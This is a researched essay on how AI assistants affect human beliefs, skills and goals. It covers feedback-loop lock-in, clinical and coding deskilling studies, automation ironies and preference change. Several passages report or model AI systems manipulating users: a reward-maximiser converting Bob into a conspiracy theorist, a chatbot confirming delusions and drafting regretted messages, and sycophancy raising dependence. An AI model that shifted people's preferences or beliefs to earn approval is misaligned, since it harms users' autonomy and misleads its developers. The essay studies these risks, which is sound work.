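AI output also becomes training data for later models. OpenAI tunes its models partly on responses written by existing ones, and text collected from the web now includes a lot of material that people produced with AI. Training on such data can make models worse, a problem known as model collapse. Selecting the data carefully should reduce the risk. Even if a developer discards a damaged model, others can still collect the text that damaged it.

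Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis is that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn the reinforced beliefs again. Over time, alternative beliefs become rare, and the population may settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly change.

Their model has $n$ users and one AI system. In each round, every user takes a noisy measurement of the same unknown quantity. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving weight $\lambda_1$ to each user's stated confidence, and sends the result back. The users combine it with their own measurements, giving weight $\lambda_2$ to the AI's confidence. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, but it partly repeats what they told it earlier, so they count their own evidence twice.

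Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The group settles on a wrong value if

$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

Recycled confidence then grows exponentially, while new measurements add a fixed amount of evidence each round. The earliest measurements come to dominate, and later ones cannot correct them. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users and equal weights, the threshold is a weight of 0.1. However, people may trust a summary of many opinions less as the group grows.

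The theorem shows that the final estimate is wrong, but the error may be small. Suppose 100 users take measurements, the AI takes none, and both weights are 0.11. The group's estimate then typically settles with an error about 2% as large as that of a single measurement, because even the early rounds average over 100 people. Lock-in would be far more harmful if the early users shared the same mistake, but the model assumes their errors are independent.

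Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small OpenAI model play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported back. Opinions on all four topics became less varied and gathered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

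This shows that the loop can produce convergence, but the set-up favoured it. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived during the debate. Real people's views also depend on their friends, the news they read and their grudges. A shared tendency of the underlying model could also have pulled all 100 simulated people in the same direction.

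For evidence from actual use, the researchers analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If models feed people's beliefs back to them, diversity should fall faster after the release of a new version trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could examine.

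Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, diversity on those subjects fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

A new version also differs from the old one in ways besides the beliefs it has learned. For example, it may be better at some tasks, which would change what people ask about. The variety of subjects people raise also measures their beliefs only indirectly, since two people can ask about abortion and disagree completely. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest a randomised experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users, which researchers could run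 without help from an AI company.

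## How users' skills and judgement change

The junior on the support team accepted faulty drafts because he lacked practice at writing replies. Somebody who saw only his approvals could have thought instead that he had once written good replies but got out of practice, that he had noticed the faults but assumed the agent knew better, or that he had read so many of the agent's drafts that its mistakes had begun to look right.

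Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have provided practice. Trusting a machine too much and adopting its biases are changes in judgement that can affect people whose skills are intact, so each of these three effects needs separate evidence.

| Effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Losing a skill | People do worse without the AI than they did before they had it, and similar people who never had it do not |
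| Never acquiring a skill | Learners who practised with the AI do worse without it than learners who practised alone |
| Trusting the system too much | People accept its wrong answers in cases they would have got right alone |
| Taking on its biases | The answers people give before they see the AI's answer shift towards its particular errors |

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people perform with AI from how well they later perform without it. Only unaided performance shows whether they have learned anything. Most workplace figures, such as code changes per day, measure performance with AI, so they can't show whether anyone's skills have changed.

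### Colonoscopy with the software off

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would make them lose skills. The best-known evidence of actual skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

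Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the software arrived, the centres used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its arrival with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex.

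The study had no comparison centres without the software, so it can't separate the software's effect from anything else that changed that winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting assisted ones. The extra workload could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer trends as possible causes. It found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

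In a letter about a study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who use software to spot growths may be reallocating their skills. Because they can rely on the software, these doctors may practise spotting growths less and concentrate on examining the whole lining of the bowel. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating.

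The main contrary result came in June 2026 from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues). The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often they found a polyp (any growth on the colon's lining) of at least 5 mm.

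| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain, but the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients. Two of the inexperienced doctors also performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, three did worse at the end than at the start and three did better.

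Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. They tested doctors after the software had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They cite eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues, which found that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance when the software is on. Doctors who kept that habit on days without the software would find fewer adenomas, even if they could still recognise one as well as before. This would be a lapse of attention, which is easier to reverse than a lost skill.

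The two studies' results may also differ for other reasons. The software did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may have paid little attention to it and so kept practising their own skills. The Norwegian study also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which suggests that the growths doctors missed there were mainly less serious ones.

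Other studies offer weak evidence in the software's favour. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with the software improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline in unassisted detection over three years, but doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

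### Programmers learning a new library

It is easier to test whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. A random half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

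In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (Anthropic, 2026), programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging (finding out why code fails). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to work out the causes themselves. Some of those errors involved the concepts the quiz tested.

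The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so the trial does not show whether the gap would last. The participants also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because a user of an agent does not even need to think of questions. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

### Patterns of use that preserved learning

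Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
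| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33%. Scores depended more on what people thought about than on what they typed, and those who copied the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. The slowest group also learned least, so spending more time on the task did not guarantee learning.

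These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working. A better programmer might ask better questions and also score higher on the quiz, even if the questions didn't help. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the patterns caused the scores.

An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues comes closer to a causal test because the researchers chose what kind of help each student received. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) describes how nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics without AI, with an unrestricted chatbot, or with an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than the group that had practised without it, while the tutor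 group did no worse.

These results fit the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), in which AI changes how much effort people make, and that effort changes their skill over time. An agent that takes over a whole task removes most of the effort unless its user deliberately puts some back, which a junior worker with a long queue of tasks has little reason to do.

### Skills gained and skills no longer needed

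Some people learn from AI at work without a tutor. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant let call-centre workers resolve 15% more issues, and that they stayed faster than before when the assistant was down. They may have learned from seeing how customers reacted to the replies it suggested, feedback that a programmer who pastes in working code doesn't get.

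Other gains last only as long as the tool is available. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton because non-technical consultants could do data science with it but not once it was gone. The chemical-plant inspector who built a monitoring application was in a similar position. A plant can still be better off with a useful application than without one, as long as somebody can tell when the readings are wrong.

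Not every lost skill matters. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax will matter less when AI writes the code. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a study of software engineering with AI, suggests that expertise may shift towards designing whole systems, interpreting context and knowing when to intervene. Van de Sande and colleagues compare the change in medicine to the arrival of calculators and autopilots. They consider this change unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent or misleading.

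That condition is hard to meet, because people may need the old skill to acquire the new one. A senior engineer who can spot a bad design has usually written and repaired a great deal of code. If juniors stop doing so, it is unclear how they would learn to judge designs. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* treats this as a problem for the whole profession.

### Trust and borrowed bias

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) tested whether people absorb an AI's errors, in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

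The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them were "more sad", a network would match the most answers by choosing "more sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with that slight bias, it did this. A network trained on accurate answers with the same bias did not exaggerate it.

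Fifty new people then did the task alongside the first network. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials, as they learned its bias. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant change.

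In the same experiment, people changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with a human partner, but in 32% when the researchers presented the human partner's answers as an AI's. The label alone made people defer almost three times as often. There was some reason to defer to the real network, which was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the original human judges.

Influence can also be useful. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a field of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the measured influence of the two was equal. People who have picked up an agent's bias may therefore underestimate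 how much it has influenced them.

The tasks were short, the judgements were hard, and participants saw the AI's answers but not the correct ones. A support clerk, by contrast, will sometimes learn of a mistake when an angry customer complains. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted. They also did not train a new network on the answers of the people the AI had influenced, so they observed only one round of the feedback loop between people and AI.

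Flattery may increase trust further. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI increased users' trust and dependence and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. People still preferred it, much as OpenAI's trial users had seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o.

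### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation can weaken the skills of the people who supervise it, mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could automate, and also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

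Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Operators also need knowledge of the plant to diagnose a fault, and they gain and keep that knowledge by controlling the plant and seeing the results. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

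Even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The company also installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who can't verify those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

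Office workers often have more time to catch mistakes than chemical plant operators do. A lawyer can spend an hour checking a contract that an agent drafted, and a programmer can test code before anyone uses it. But a plant has alarms for abnormal pressure, whereas no alarm goes off when a well-written letter misstates the refund policy, so the reviewer has to know the policy to notice the error.

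### When checking gets worse as the agent gets better

Suppose the support agent makes a mistake in a share $e$ of its drafts, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those mistakes. The share of customers who receive a faulty reply is

$$e(1-c).$$

If the agent makes mistakes in 10% of drafts ($e$) and reviewers catch 90% of them ($c$), then 1% of replies are faulty. If a new version halves the agent's mistakes to 5%, but reviewers are out of practice and catch only 70% of them, the share of faulty replies rises to 1.5%, so customers are worse off even though the agent has improved. With other numbers, the agent's improvement would outweigh the reviewers' decline. For example, if the agent made mistakes in fewer than 1% of drafts, customers would be better off than at the start even if nobody checked the drafts.

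*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* found that software teams without enough safeguards often lost the gains from AI to extra review work, defects found late and a build-up of code that only seemed correct. The trial with Trio suggests one way this could get worse, since the programmers who learned with AI were weakest at debugging, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally easy to catch. Reviewers who have learned a mistake from the agent will almost never catch it, however carefully they read. Suppose the agent's drafts wrongly tell customers that damaged parcels don't qualify for a refund. After months of reading this, staff may believe it and approve every draft that repeats it. When the engineers next tune the agent on accepted drafts, they will reinforce the mistake. A second reviewer from the same team would add little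 protection, having learned the policy from the same drafts. A new colleague who has read the original policy would be more likely to notice the mistake, as would a customer who disputes the refusal.

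## How an assistant can change the goals it serves

The support staff wrongly learned from their agent that damaged parcels don't qualify for a refund, but reading the policy would correct their mistake. An agent can also change what people want, and there may be nothing to check that change against.

Suppose a coffee shop owner asks an agent for pictures of a modern interior to guide a refurbishment. After a dozen pictures, she decides she would rather have a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. She may have wanted that all along but been unable to describe it. She may have had no real preference until the pictures gave her options to compare. She may have noticed that the modern interiors left no room for the prams that fill her shop every morning, which is a good reason to change her mind. Or the agent may have drawn mostly cosy rooms, because earlier users rated those highly, until nothing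 else looked right to her. In that case, she would be annoyed to find out why her preference had changed.

The conversation log could be much the same in all four cases. It matters whether anyone can tell them apart, because a good assistant would help people discover, form and sensibly revise their goals without pushing them towards goals by means they would reject.

### Goals that take shape during the work

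Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, use a request like the café owner's to argue that work can change its own goal. In the usual picture of optimisation, a person starts with a goal $G_0$ and the agent makes better and better attempts at it. Fourati and colleagues let the goal change from one round to the next:

$$G_{t+1} = \Phi(h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the interaction so far, including every picture, comment and change of plan, and $\Phi$ is the process that turns this history into the next goal. Two owners who start with the same goal could therefore end up with different goals if the agent shows them different pictures.

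They call the process target emergence. Interaction can reveal a goal the person already had, refine a vague goal by making it specific, or constitute a goal by creating or replacing the standard of success. Constitution covers the owner who forms her first preference, the one who remembers the prams and the one the agent has worn down. The categories describe how a goal changed, not whether the change was good. To assess that, the model separately tracks the person's own evaluation, since a goal can stop changing without the person endorsing it. For example, the owner might settle on the café because she is tired of looking at pictures.

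Fourati and colleagues conclude that some work will need people however capable AI becomes. Even if a very capable agent could predict the neighbourhood café and draw it at once, they argue, the owner might reject it because she hasn't seen the alternatives that would have made it attractive. The agent could persuade her with an explanation instead of the dozen pictures, but it would then have helped to form her goal as well as predicting it.

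This is a good answer for goals that depend on the route by which people reach them, but nobody knows how common those goals are, and the paper presents a theory but no experiment. It proposes a test in which people who start with similar aims see different sequences of proposals, and researchers check whether their standards diverge. Fourati and colleagues warn that ordinary changes of mind could look the same as an effect of the proposals. Assigning the sequences at random would solve much of that problem, because ordinary changes of mind should be equally common in every group.

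### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An agent that developers train to satisfy people can do so by changing what satisfies them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process to cover this. Their model is

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the outside world, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The symbol $\theta$, which earlier stood for a predictive model's adjustable numbers, now stands for the person's state of mind, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the agent. $\Theta$ is the set of all such states. $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change both. $R_\theta$ is the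 score that a person in state $\theta$ gives an action.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function, but a person may score the same action differently in March and in June. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. More computing power can't resolve the ambiguity, because somebody has to decide which of those reward functions should count.

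In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, and rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his original state.

Suppose the system acts $H$ times, shows Bob conspiracy theories every time, and collects the score he gives at that moment. The first action earns −100 and each of the other $H-1$ earns 100, so the total is

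$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

| Whose scores count | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | $100(H-2)$ | $10H$ |
| The original Bob's throughout | $-100H$ | $10H$ |
| The conspiracy theorist's throughout | $100H$ | $-100H$ |

If we add up the scores Bob gives at each step, influencing him earns 0 over two steps, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it earns 100 against 30, and the gap grows with each further step. A system that maximises this total will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. It will do so even if nobody programs it to favour conspiracy theories, because its actions can change Bob, and the changed Bob gives higher scores.

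A stronger objection from Bob would only delay this. If he scored the first showing at −1,000, influencing him would still give the higher total from the thirteenth step onwards. Bob could lower his first score in proportion to how long the system will run, so that influence never gives the higher total, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to reverse this. Adding the scores up also assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the converted Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute.

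The simplest remedy is to use the original Bob's scores throughout. The system then leaves him alone. But this rule protects whatever preferences a person had when the system started, good or bad. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist to begin with, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns, even though he would have come to question them on his own. Asking him again later may not help, because if the system has kept him in that state of mind, he may well ask to stay in it.

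### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules that an agent could follow and found a serious weakness in each.

| Preferences the agent serves | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step |
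| The person's at the start | Can freeze goals that the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still allow unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, provided the agent doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves the agent with nothing it may do |
| The person's at the next step only | Makes the agent less capable, and some influence pays off immediately |
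| One version of the person, chosen in advance as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person into another |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the agent | Often permits only inaction |

Current systems roughly follow some of these rules. A recommender that learns from clicks roughly serves the preferences people have at each moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to serving the preferences they have at the end, so it rewards the model for winning the rater over. Planning over a shorter period removes some bad incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

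The rule that no version of the person may end up worse off is the most cautious of the eight, but it still allows some influence. A tutor could change a student's tastes if the student would approve both before and after the change. In Bob's case the rule allows only doing nothing, because the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory.

The comparison uses small invented examples in which the designer knows what the person wants in each state of mind and how each action will change that state. These examples are enough to prove that a rule can fail, but not to show how often it would fail in use. Real designers would know much less, so choosing a rule would be harder for them.

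### The poet and the personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he has done nothing to become one. His AI assistant could motivate him. If it does, he will become a poet and find that he dislikes the life.

An assistant that serves the preferences Derek started with will make him a poet and keep him writing poetry, however unhappy he becomes. It also changes those preferences. An assistant that serves his preferences at each moment will leave him contented on the whole, but with his greatest ambition unfulfilled. Nobody in the story needs to deceive Derek, and people who know all the facts could still disagree about which assistant treated him better. Some would say that a life's ambition outweighs years of discontent, and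 others that the man who has to live as a poet should decide.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a better formula may not settle such cases. In their example, a woman called Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores further nudges at 100 and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. These numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Yet many people would side with the original Bob against the conspiracy theorist and with the energetic Diana against the tired one, and no rule based only on the numbers can give both answers.

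A critic could object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Bob has come to believe things that are false, while Diana is right that exercise does her good, and she may have hired the trainer for this purpose. The objection is fair, and Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases. But they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for an agent that has to deal with hobbies, politics and travel plans. Their model also can't directly represent a wish about how one changes. For example, Diana might be willing to let the trainer nag her but not play on her fears about her weight.

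### When a measure replaces an aim

Organisations can lose track of their goals too, often because somebody has started to measure something. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how in *Value Capture* (2024). A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version, typically simplified or numerical, and that version, exactly as given, comes to dominate their reasoning on the subject. For example, Nguyen's relative went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits and refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps.

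Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, the schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that the rankings came to dominate most applicants' choices. A school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so administrators had to chase the rankings even if their own values stayed the same. Nguyen treats this as a matter of bad incentives, and applies the term "value capture" to the applicants, most of whom seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake.

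The support team's first-contact target could be either. Before October the team presumably wanted customers to have their problems solved and to feel that somebody had listened. Staff would probably still say they want this. But if they now judge a reply, a colleague or a whole week by the share of requests settled at first contact, then in practice they have adopted that figure as their standard. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which people describe their values in the same words as before but use the measure to judge whether they are living up to them. If staff close requests quickly only because the manager is counting, they are more like the law school administrators. Dropping the target would show which is the case. Staff who had merely complied would soon start writing second replies again, whereas staff whose aims had changed would feel that a second reply was a failure.

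People can use a measure without being captured by it. Nguyen contrasts capture with the controlled use of a proxy, in which people aim at a simple figure day to day but regularly ask whether it still serves what they care about. Each month, the manager could phone twenty customers whose requests the team had closed, and change the target if too many were still waiting for a parcel. The manager might also decide that a clear target is worth its drawbacks. Nguyen accepts that it sometimes is, and people often buy a Fitbit because they want it to change them.

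This can happen without anyone intending it. The agent's developers may have displayed the figure because software can calculate it easily. The manager then adopted it, and staff helped the forecasts come true. A figure is also easier to defend in a meeting than a customer's feeling that somebody had listened, which is hard to record as a number. Nguyen notes that metrics make it easy to justify oneself because their designers made them easy to understand.

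Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a more recent interview in which Nguyen says that the simplified version of a value can come from a technology as well as an institution. An agent could do more with that version than a Fitbit can. Once the agent has the figure, it can sort the queue by that figure, draft replies that improve it and write the monthly report about it.

### Distorted beliefs and regretted messages

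The largest study of such influence in real use is about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A change in behaviour isn't enough by itself, and losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

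Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as Claude confirming a delusion, a user asking it to decide who is right in a quarrel, or a user leaving a series of personal decisions to it. They separately counted signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
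|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

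A chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were both rarer, but each still occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

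Sharma and colleagues also analyzed users' ratings of a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. The share was lower than average when users had acted against their own values, largely because those users tended to express regret.

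Two groups of about 50 cases each show the difference. In one, people came to believe in elaborate conspiracies or in a love interest's hidden feelings, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them went on believing. In the other, people regretted sending partners, relatives and exes messages that Claude had drafted, and made remarks like "it wasn't me". The believers resemble the converted Bob, who is pleased with the system that converted him. If developers train on users' approval, they may therefore reward this influence. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use in training, which scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting answers by its scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

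The ratings are weaker evidence than they look because users choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more restrained answer. The potential for disempowerment rose among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings or because those who left them had become more willing to confide in Claude.

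AI models classified the conversations. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and moderate and severe are one level apart. The study didn't follow people across conversations, so it would have missed anyone who later regretted a decision and didn't return to say so. It also covers only one company's consumer chatbot, and two of its four researchers, including the lead, worked for that company. It provides little evidence about agents in offices. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had very low rates, but an office agent's advice on whom to promote may have more in common with the conversations about relationships.

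### Telling good influence from bad

Teachers, doctors and friends constantly change people's goals, often on purpose, and people are grateful to them. Fourati and colleagues acknowledge that when a goal forms during the work, nobody can remove the influence without also removing the help. This is a good reason to reject any rule that forbids influence altogether, but it doesn't show that all influence is equally acceptable, since cults also change people's goals.

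An AI adviser also differs from a friend in its reach and its training. The same few systems advise millions of people, so a slight leaning in one of them can pull many people's goals in the same direction. Fourati and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety target collapse. Developers may also retrain a system whose advice pleased people so that it pleases them more.

Fourati and colleagues consider influence unacceptable when it is manipulative, meaning that it steers people while undermining their ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect it. To check for this, one could ask whether the agent disclosed its influence, whether the person endorses the change on reflection, and whether they can easily undo it.

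Disclosure would have helped the café owner, who could have asked for different pictures if she had known that the agent favoured cosy rooms. It does less for the buyer of a Fitbit, who knows that the device will change her behaviour and may miss the opera anyway. It would also have done little for the support team's manager, who already knew where the first-contact figure came from. A developer can disclose only the influence it knows about, and it may not know about leanings that a system has picked up in training.

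Asking people afterwards whether they endorse the change would catch the regretted messages. It would miss most of the people who adopted distorted beliefs, because the influence also changed how they judge it. Asking beforehand can rule out changes that people would later endorse, as when the tired Diana would refuse a trainer she would later thank. Ideally, we would ask what a person would think if they were fully informed and had all the time they needed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state, so somebody else would have to guess the answer.

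Fourati and colleagues want agents to let people return to earlier versions of their work and goals, but habits are harder to restore than files. The manager could delete the first-contact target in an afternoon, but staff might keep rushing their replies for months. The people who regretted their messages could not undo the effect on those who had read them. Sometimes people want a change to be hard to undo. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either make her first request useless by obeying or openly overrule her by refusing.

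Bob's case could pass all three tests. The system could label every conspiracy theory and tell him what it was likely to do to him. He would endorse the change once it had happened, and he would return to his old self as soon as the system stopped. The case against the system is that he objected at the start and that the theories are false. Diana also objected at the start, so that case depends mostly on the theories being false, and somebody would have to check that without relying on Bob's opinion.

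## Measuring what an agent caused

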